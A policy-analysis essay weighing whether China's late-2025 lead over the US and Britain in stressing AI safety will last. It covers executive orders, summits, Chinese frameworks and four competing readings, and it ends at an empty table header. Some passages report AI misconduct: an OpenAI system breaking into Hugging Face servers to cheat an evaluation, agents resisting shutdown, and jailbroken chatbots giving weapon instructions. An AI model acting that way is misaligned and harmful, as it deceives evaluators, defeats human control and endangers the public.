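# Indicators for judging whether the China–West reversal on AI safety will last

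## How China and the West came to trade places on AI safety

AI safety is the field of policy and research concerned with serious harm from artificial intelligence. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or act outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop or correct, which specialists call loss of control. Governments began to work seriously on AI safety in 2023, after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. They focused on frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable yet built. The United States and Britain led that effort, and China took part.

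By late 2025 some observers said China and the West had traded places on AI safety. The US government had cancelled its main safety order and was speaking against international governance of AI. Britain had taken the word "safety" out of the name of its testing institute. China was calling for safety oversight at home and a new world body for AI. "The reversal" is the claim that after 2024 China came to stress AI safety in its policy and diplomacy more than the US and some of its allies did, the opposite of 2023. The claim is about emphasis, so it could be true even if Chinese models were less safe than American ones.

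### The starting point in late 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023), its most demanding part, relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building the largest models. Those companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The dangers to test for included biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Until Commerce set other thresholds,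 the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Section 4.2 did not require companies to get official approval before releasing a model.

Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including the US, Britain and China, as well as the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, citing both deliberate misuse and "issues of control". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to keep meeting, but took on no binding duties. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a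 state body to test models and research their risks. The US launched its own institute the same month.

A second Bletchley text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), has a shorter list of governments. Ten countries, including the US, Britain, Japan and Singapore, plus the EU, backed cooperation with AI companies on testing. China had joined the general statement but is not on this list, so its part in 2023 was limited. The list alone does not show whether Beijing declined or the hosts left it out.

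China's reasons for signing the Bletchley Declaration were also unclear. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he argues that signing gave China a place in the discussions whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the declaration. Still, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Xi Jinping had presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for keeping AI under human control. So China was not an opponent of AI safety in 2023, and "trading places" exaggerates how far apart China and the West were at the start.

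### Washington and London change course

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day through Executive Order 14148, a long list of cancellations in which the AI order is item (ggg). The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the text, along with a letter of 17 March in which Trump reported to Congress that 14148 had revoked the AI order. Secondary sources often name the wrong order. The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich economies that keeps a database of AI policies, credits the revocation to Executive Order 14179 and dates that order to 20 January.

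Order 14179 came three days later, on 23 January, and dealt with the agency actions that the first order had left in place. Its Federal Register text, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already refers to Biden's order as "revoked". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of a new policy of American "global AI dominance". He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

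The next summit in the Bletchley series met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. China signed the final declaration, but the US and Britain did not. Nobody disputes that the two countries declined to sign, though counts of the signatories vary slightly. The 11 February list in *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), from the French president's office, has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts 61 countries and blocs.

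The Paris summit declaration is weaker evidence of the reversal than it looks, though it is often cited first. Most of it concerns access to AI, energy use, jobs and public-interest projects, and only one short paragraph deals with safety. In that paragraph, the signatories credit the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and note the voluntary commitments made there, but they add no new commitment on frontier models. A government's decision to sign or refuse therefore may not reflect how much it cares about catastrophic risk.

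Britain and the United States also refused to sign for different reasons. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson who complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security, in effect asking for more on some of the harder risks. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the language of inclusivity. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reports that Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Vance's speech is better evidence of the American change than the missing signature is.

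Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. On 14 February Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and on 3 June the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, which traces the wider Western shift, Kraus (2025) concedes that the British change could be seen as mostly branding. But the remits of both institutes changed too. The British institute announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had earlier promised to study bias and misinformation. The American one gained the task of guarding US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments,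 which has little to do with testing. Both kept the job of examining dangerous capabilities, so their names alone are poor evidence of how much safety work they do, and staff and budgets are better evidence.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, made the sharpest American statement at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight at the same meeting. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li, calls this a reversal of the roles the two countries had played two years earlier. That description fits global governance reasonably well, but safety is a separate question. A government can reject a world body and still impose strict rules at home, or champion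 one mainly to gain influence.

### What Beijing did over the same period

China's moves began before Trump's election. From 15 to 18 July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly once every five years. Its decision included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the party's English version. Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

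It is one clause in a very long document, so much of its meaning comes from its position. It appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, and directly after a line on cybersecurity. The party's worries about what generative AI might publish appear briefly in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the leadership was thinking here of large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. It remained unclear which threats the leaders meant. An official explainer covered employment, privacy and international norms, while an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, covered the safety of large general-purpose models.

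Two voluntary documents followed within five months. In September 2024 the national standards committee for cybersecurity, known as TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, notes that the framework covers misuse in biology and cyberattacks as well as loss of control, and that it encourages sharing information on incidents. The framework is guidance and has less standing than even a formal standard. In December the country's AI Industry Alliance announced that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had agreed to safety commitments. The companies promised research on frontier safety and suitable precautions for open-source releases, but Concordia AI found no timetable for doing so.

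In January 2025, the month Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI needs safety measures as a car needs brakes. The following month, China signed the Paris AI summit statement, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries to "safeguard security", according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. The same week, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes.

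The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with instructions to promote American AI worldwide and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi repeated the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn, which is why some accounts date it to October. Safety governance is one of thirteen points in the Chinese plan. Others cover infrastructure, data, standards and help for developing countries, so the plan is at least as much an offer of development as a safety programme. The second edition of TC260's framework, published on 15 September, paid more attention to loss of control than the first.

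| Date | United States and Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 (30 Oct); both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration and launch safety institutes | Xi presents the Global AI Governance Initiative; China signs the Bletchley Declaration |
| Jul 2024 | | Third Plenum calls for AI safety oversight (15–18 Jul) |
| Autumn 2024 | US announces an international network of safety institutes | TC260 publishes the first AI Safety Governance Framework (Sep) |
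| Dec 2024 | | 17 companies agree to safety commitments |
| Jan 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order (20 Jan) and orders a review of actions under it (23 Jan) | Ding compares AI safety to a car's brakes |
| Feb 2025 | Both decline to sign in Paris; Britain renames its institute (14 Feb) | China signs in Paris; CnAISDA launches |
| Jun 2025 | US renames its institute (3 Jun) | |
| Jul 2025 | US releases its AI Action Plan (23 Jul) | China publishes its Action Plan and proposes WAICO (26 Jul) |
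| Sep 2025 | US rejects global governance of AI at the Security Council (24 Sep) | TC260 publishes the second framework (15 Sep); China backs multilateral oversight at the Council |

The plenum met six months before Trump's revocation, so China's first steps cannot have been a response to it. China and the United States moved in the same direction on AI safety during the second half of 2024, and the gap opened only when the United States changed course.

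The US and Chinese columns also list different kinds of measures. In 2023 the US put a legal reporting duty on frontier developers, while the Chinese entries consist of a party instruction, voluntary guidance, company pledges and diplomatic proposals. On this record, China had taken over the American role as a public advocate of safety by late 2025, but had not legally required frontier developers to report on severe risks.

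### One Chinese word for safety and security

Much of this evidence is translated from Chinese, and most of the difficulty comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Depending on context, it can refer to keeping a model under human control, protecting a network from hackers, or the political security of the party. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where he cannot tell which sense is meant.

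TC260's own documents show how wide the range of *anquan* is. In February 2024, seven months before the framework, the committee issued a technical document on *anquan* assessments for generative AI. It mainly covered content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. Companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must test it against questions on these risks and give regulators access before release. Concordia AI counted 302 systems registered by the end of 2024. These requirements are stricter than anything in Biden's order, but they mostly screen for something other than AI safety. An analyst who translates *anquan* as "safety" throughout could therefore wrongly conclude that China had led on AI safety since 2023.

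The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator's choice can change how a policy reads in English. Concordia AI observes that the official English text of the plenum decision uses "safety", where the English versions of some earlier party documents used "security". The change may reflect a real narrowing of meaning or a choice made with foreign readers in mind, and the Chinese word would be the same in either case. The British renaming nearly disappears in Chinese for the same reason, since *anquan* could translate both the old name and the new one.

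The practical remedy is to judge a text by the risks it lists rather than by the word. A Chinese document is evidence of the reversal if it covers loss of control or the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks, but not if it covers only unwelcome content. Both editions of the framework meet this test, and the plenum clause does too, though less certainly.

English has a milder version of the problem. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a polite name for left-wing policy on race, gender and misinformation. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" of that sort. An American official who stops using the word "safety" may therefore be rejecting content moderation without objecting to tests for biological weapons.

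### Which West?

The governments grouped as "the West" have not moved together. Most American allies signed in Paris, including Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea and all 27 EU member states. The US executive branch has moved furthest from its 2023 position. Britain has moved only partly, since its government refused to sign one declaration for its own reasons but kept an institute devoted to testing.

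Some of the Western shift began before Trump's second term. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although it had proposed bringing such models under the law about 18 months earlier. Kraus connects France's change of position to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company with close ties to President Emmanuel Macron's circle. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability, and the G7 issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes a large share of the Western shift to the Trump administration, and much of the rest to commercial pressure and competition with China.

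Several jurisdictions nevertheless kept or adopted frontier rules, meaning legal duties on developers of frontier models concerning severe risks. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models. These began to apply on 2 August 2025 and include risk assessment and incident reporting for the most capable models. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are similar state laws. A company can therefore face frontier rules in California and the EU that the US federal government does not impose.

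### What "durable" means

The events of 2025 show that a gap opened, but they cannot show that it will last, because nearly all of the American entries come from the first eight months of a single administration. A reversal is durable if it is likely to outlast a change of government, a shock such as a serious accident or attack involving AI, or a shift in relative capability. Such a shift would matter because if Chinese developers drew level with American ones, or fell much further behind, that could change what they give up by being cautious.

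There are four possible outcomes:

- The reversal persists, with China continuing to stress safety more than the US and some of its allies do.
- The sides return to their 2023 roles. Washington leads on safety again, and Beijing takes part without leading.
- Both come to stress safety. China keeps its present emphasis and the US recovers its own.
- Both drop it, most likely because each fears losing ground to the other.

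Only the first outcome is a durable reversal. The other three would have very different consequences, and evidence against the first is not enough to tell which of them to expect. For example, a new American safety law would narrow the gap, but whether it was evidence for the second outcome or the third would depend on what China did next.

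## Four readings of the reversal

Writers who agree that the reversal happened disagree about its cause, and each cause implies a different forecast. If the two governments have settled into roles that suit them, the gap should last. If one American administration produced it, the gap could close when that administration leaves office. Some writers doubt that much changed except the vocabulary, and others think the events of 2026 pushed both governments towards safety. One writer makes most of the case for the vocabulary reading. The other three readings combine points from several people, who might not accept the whole reading.

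### A lasting exchange

The case for a lasting exchange of roles is that each government gains from the role it took up in 2025 and would lose something by giving it up. Tao (2025) comes closest to making the full argument in *South-South cooperation*, an article for the consultancy Sinolytics. Tao contrasts an American "race to win" strategy with China's effort to present itself as a partner to developing countries, and treats both as part of a contest for influence and markets. Most of the other support comes from writing about one country at a time.

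*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes how Washington's idea of the AI race changed. Biden's officials thought the US could lead the race but not necessarily win it. If a race has no visible end, it makes sense to protect your advantage while managing the risks. Trump's officials think the US can and should win, so privacy, bias and misinformation matter to them only as far as they affect the result.

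They also want other countries to buy American. Werbach quotes a White House adviser who wanted as much of the world's AI use as possible to run on American models and hardware. According to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed diplomats in a July 2026 cable to advertise American AI products as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of money. A government with that export policy has little reason to welcome foreign rules that would bind its own companies.

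This can make the American position durable only if the position isn't Trump's alone, and the idea of a race with China is older than his second term. Kraus points out that in autumn 2024, under Biden, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" extremely capable AI.

The technology industry also has an interest in keeping the idea alive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used fear of China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, partly to argue for lighter regulation. It quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, on how policy gets made in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

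Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, gives a further reason to expect the American position to last. On a trip to Washington, people told her that the US could regulate the pace of AI development once it was further ahead of China. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she concludes that the obstacle is mostly psychological. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans have kept describing China as catching up or about to win. If she is right, "get ahead first" will remain an argument against regulation however large the lead is and whoever is president.

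China's gains are easier to see. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, was founded in July 2026 with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) classes all 29 as Global South countries, a group in which it includes Russia as well as Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. It also reports that Beijing plans a large expansion. Xi promised to help members build their own AI capacity. Hajdari gives one concrete example, 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries over five years, and notes that the headquarters is in Shanghai and the staff come from Chinese ministries.

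A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis, written before the launch, suggests that China could use such a body to settle a common position among the members and then coordinate their stance at the United Nations, which China calls the "main channel" for governing AI. Werbach adds that Chinese influence inside international organisations is bound to grow while Washington dismisses global governance, although the organisations may come to matter less.

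Oversight of AI also serves the party at home. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, Lee (2026) argues that the leadership's immediate worry is losing control of information, data and social order as AI spreads. Rules that give officials access to models before release ease that worry, so China would want them even without foreign attention.

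The problem with this reading is that nearly all of China's gains come from governance, and few depend on safety. Training courses, free models and a say in AI governance could win friends in Africa and Southeast Asia whether or not China did anything about loss of control. Even that say may be limited. *From innovation to deployment*, an academic commentary, finds that the promises to developing countries "lack operational substance". The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls the list of members impressive but notes that China's efforts in other fields of global governance have sometimes failed. China could therefore keep championing global AI governance for years while its emphasis on safety faded.

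### A swing tied to one US administration

A president began the American retreat with a signature, and another president could reverse it the same way. Kraus supplies most of the evidence for this reading in a passage headed "The Trump Effect". The forecast of a return to the situation in 2023 is inferred from his account of the causes.

Kraus lists the international work on AI that the Biden administration led. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, said a G7 code of conduct for AI developers was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had first made to the Biden White House. The US introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries, including China, supported. It was an early signatory of the Council of Europe's AI treaty and promoted a declaration on the military use of AI. Biden also raised AI with Xi several times, and the two agreed that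 humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Most of these efforts stalled or lost priority in 2025, and the change of president is the obvious explanation.

Much of Trump's hostility also had little to do with AI. In his first term he withdrew, or moved to withdraw, from the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the World Health Organization, among others. Biden reversed the decisions on Paris and the WHO on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump ordered both withdrawals again in January 2025. If AI governance belongs on that list, US policy on it could go back and forth in the same way.

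The administration's influence on allies might also fade when it leaves office. Kraus describes a February 2025 executive order that threatened tariffs and other measures against foreign taxes and rules that harm American technology companies. He suggests that leaders who want to calm relations with Washington may hesitate to push for AI policies that Trump dislikes. A friendlier president would remove that reason to hesitate.

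A later administration would have existing programmes and laws to build on. Werbach observes that Trump's officials narrowed the safety institutes and related standards programmes to cybersecurity and alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. These are the areas where officials of both parties accept that catastrophic harm is possible. Several state laws on frontier models also remain in force. On this reading, the midterm elections of November 2026 and the presidential election of 2028 matter more than anything Beijing does.

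But Kraus himself says that the Trump administration "cannot singlehandedly explain" the change. Besides France's turn against binding rules in 2023, he notes that NATO began planning in 2024 to adopt new technology faster and Britain kept postponing its AI bill. Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat who signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024, later supported a federal moratorium on such laws. The commercial pressure behind these moves will not end with Trump's term.

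Werbach raises a different doubt, which is that Biden's and Trump's policies have more in common than their rhetoric suggests, since both tried to keep the US ahead of China. A new president might restore the tone of 2023 but much less of the policy. An explanation based on American elections also doesn't show whether China would step back from AI safety if Washington returned to it.

### A change in words only

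Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks many foreigners have misread what China means by safety. He advises expecting "China first, not safety first". His articles partly answer Sheehan, whose 2024 work for the Carnegie Endowment found "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and officials share foreign concerns about extreme risks.

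In a 2025 article for the China Media Project, Colville examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had issued that March in the name of AI safety. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and guard against 31 listed risks. Some of the risks would be familiar anywhere, but the standards, like the 2024 chatbot requirements, emphasize political content. Ten of the 17 companies behind the safety commitments of December 2024 had contributed to these standards. Colville infers that the standards are a fairly good guide to what the companies meant by "safety" in those commitments.

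He then questioned three Chinese chatbots. When he asked about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, the answers from DeepSeek's and Zhipu AI's models contained official statements but no programmes. The answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 listed some, along with praise for the government's own work. Zhipu's model also produced a denial that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process". *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, approaches the subject similarly under the heading "From AI safety to political control".

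Colville separately tested how models handle dangerous requests, which can't be judged from their political answers. In late 2025 the China Media Project reported that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had readily given accurate instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. The testers needed about five minutes and a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. OpenAI closed their accounts after one attempt. DeepSeek's own technical papers had already reported that its model failed against such tricks up to three times as often as comparable models. The company said an additional control system solved the problem, but Colville's team got its results on DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running.

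Colville's tests were informal, and he does not say how many attempts he made. He compares his five minutes with UK AISI's finding that some models take up to seven hours to break. The seven-hour figure describes the most resistant models in the British tests, so the comparison does not measure the general gap between Chinese and American models. Still, his main question is fair, because China regulates chatbots far more heavily than the US does, yet its models failed at something basic.

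Colville thinks safety gives way when it conflicts with the national strategy. AI Plus, the State Council's main AI programme, aims to spread AI through the whole economy. According to Lee, its targets are for adoption of AI agents and other smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Sheehan calls it China's biggest AI policy of recent years. Colville argues that local officials who must meet such targets have often set safety rules aside, as they did with environmental law during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s.

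Colville also found an official motive. An expert commentary published with the 2025 safety framework said the framework would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so make it easier for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

Kimi K3 points the same way. The Chinese company Moonshot AI produced the model in the summer of 2026. It came close to the best American models, and Beijing was content to let anyone download it. A government that feared catastrophic misuse would probably have hesitated to allow that. *Risk and reward*, a column in the newspaper DT Next, compares the American view of frontier models to nuclear weapons and the Chinese view to nuclear energy, a technology to share and sell.

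American and British officials changed their language on AI safety, but the EU and some American states had laws regulating frontier AI, and China had none by the end of 2025. On this reading, China and the West did not swap positions in any important way, and a forecast should ignore the speeches.

No one seems to have published a repeat of Colville's misuse tests on the models of 2026, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Red Lines* (2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems that anyone can download, and calls them a growing threat. Hajdari adds that China's pre-release reviews do not cover changes users later make to a model, and that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training. Some companies have become more careful. Thorbecke (2026),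 in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Alibaba kept its more powerful model closed. These steps do not show whether the new models would resist the trick that worked in 2025.

Sacks gives the most direct reply to this reading in a November 2026 *Financial Times* column. She objects to the common Western claim that American safety researchers protect humanity while China protects only the Communist Party. She says Americans use that claim as an excuse to block new safeguards at home. She does not deny the censorship, and cites a September 2026 warning by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours.

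But Sacks argues that Chinese officials now work on other risks as well. Her best example is a report on the risks of advanced AI, published in September 2026 by authors linked to the CAC. She says that at first glance it could pass for an American or European document. It covers attacks on energy, transport and health systems, and catastrophic loss of control over a superintelligent AI. It recommends evaluating systems before release and monitoring them afterwards.

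She also cites a new regulation on companion chatbots, which aims to prevent self-harm and suicide. It worried companies so much that some removed their products from app stores. Her other example is a Supreme People's Court decision that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for the harm they cause.

Sacks successfully rebuts the claim that Chinese "safety" means only censorship. Judged by the risks it lists, the September report is plainly about AI safety. The report is her best example, but it helps less against the broader claim about words and practice, because a report is also words. The same limit applies to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects official Chinese statements. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns on extinction risk. The chatbot regulation and the court decision impose real costs on companies, but they deal with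 vulnerable users and ordinary liability, not frontier risks.

The reading is weakest where it infers insincerity from poor practice, because Chinese safety work may lag for lack of means. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* rejects both the idea that China does not care about AI risk and the idea that it has been converted. It argues that the main shortage is money, since independent safety researchers in China have almost none. Concern for political control is also compatible with concern about runaway AI. Thorbecke thinks the first may even encourage the second, because a party obsessed with control has little reason to tolerate machines that nobody controls.

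### A common turn towards safety

In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without human instruction. Hajdari, writing soon after the news came out, describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. On the Chinese side, Sacks says the newest edition of the country's safety framework responds to recent cases, including AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that resisted being switched off.

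Employees of the American laboratories reacted first. More than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards a technology that could destroy humanity. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

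Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing a coordinated slowdown in development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Amodei added the condition that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed, which shows how closely the calls for restraint were tied to China.

The argument that such events would move both governments had already been made. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Carnegie Endowment (2026) article urged him to discuss AI with Xi. American models had just found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and the article predicted that Chinese models would soon match them. Each government would then face comparable dangers from its own companies and the other side's.

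That would be a change from 2024, when the two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

By the autumn of 2026 both sides had moved somewhat. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In China, the internet regulator and the state planning commission sent officials into the laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

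Chinese companies have shifted as well. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model. The report includes outsiders' tests for frontier risks, and Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include them. She expects each side's self-interest to achieve more than a formal agreement would. This is the best argument for the reading, because a government threatened by a dangerous model from a developer in its own country has a reason to act even if it doesn't trust the other government.

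China's standards committee has issued an edition of its framework every September since 2024, so the 2026 edition would probably have appeared without the Hugging Face incident. Its release date is therefore weaker evidence than its response to recent agent incidents. Thorbecke writes that this edition explicitly adds the risk of losing control, but both earlier editions had covered it.

The strongest evidence against a common turn is that neither government accepted the call to slow down. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Lee reports that Trump had called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy". China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House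 commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but Delo notes that it does not require them to tell regulators or set any deadline for doing so.

The two governments may also be worried about different things. In Lee's account, Americans argue about safety versus speed, while the Chinese mostly argue about control versus speed. Some people in China fear that models may escape human oversight, but they have much less authority than the security services or economic planners. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, adds a technical reason. Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself, but they have less computing power and think a runaway process is still far off, so they see little reason to slow down now and would rather catch up.

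Many in Beijing also seem to think that the state could handle a rogue system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests the response would be to pull the plug, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. Smith therefore wants China to be "properly scared", which he thinks it is not yet.

A worse incident might change that, but it would not necessarily bring the two countries together. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But she expects that China would then close itself off and not share what it had learned,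 based on its conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic.

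## Where the readings disagree and which signals can separate them

The four readings explain the events of 2025 about equally well, so reexamining those events will not settle which one is right. Their predictions differ more, mostly because of four cruxes, or questions whose answers should change which reading a person believes.

### The four cruxes

The readings disagree about what drives US policy. If it is the party in power, the American position could swing back under a president with other views. If it is the technology, a dangerous enough model would push any president towards frontier rules, and both countries might turn to safety together. The exchange of roles would last only if both American parties care most about beating China, so that neither an election nor a new model changes much.

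Some evidence from 2026 favours the technological explanation. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* links the Trump administration's decision to open talks with China to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that "seems to have spooked officials". This case is useful because the president stayed the same while the models changed. If a new president signed a frontier AI law just after a major accident, it would be hard to tell whether the new president or the accident had caused it.

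Parts of US policy fit neither reading. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that controls on chip exports to China began under Trump in 2020. Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times, and Trump's second administration at first talked of simplifying them, not ending them.

If Chinese commitments don't bind developers, that supports the view that only the words changed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC, China's internet regulator, did not hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and kept its influence through yearly updates to the voluntary framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) examines how China could extend its existing requirements to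 make tests for dangerous capabilities compulsory, which implies that they were not compulsory in late 2025.

One signal is whether either side pays for testing, because testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and access to the model, while a speech takes none of these. The kind of testing also matters. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a Chinese benchmark, run by a think tank linked to the state, that put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. A test of that kind checks whether a model produces forbidden text. Biden's order focused on how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with the internet, which is harder to measure. A Chinese budget for "safety testing" could therefore grow without paying for much work on catastrophic risk.

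China's caution about AI may depend on its being behind. A follower gives up little by calling for restraint, since restraint would slow the leader more. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues more generally that a rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its aims, because open hostility could provoke stronger states into blocking its rise. Its cooperation while it is weak is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave once it is strong. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when its cooperation with American-led institutions reassured few people in Washington because a hostile China would have cooperated too.

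Yoder writes about foreign policy in general. In AI, a country that reaches the frontier also has reason to fear its own models, so catching up could make Beijing either more or less supportive of AI safety.

### What each reading predicts

The predictions below are inferences from the readings, and the writers associated with each reading might dispute some of them.

| Signal | Lasting exchange | Swing tied to one administration | Change in words only | Common turn towards safety |
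|---|---|---|---|---|
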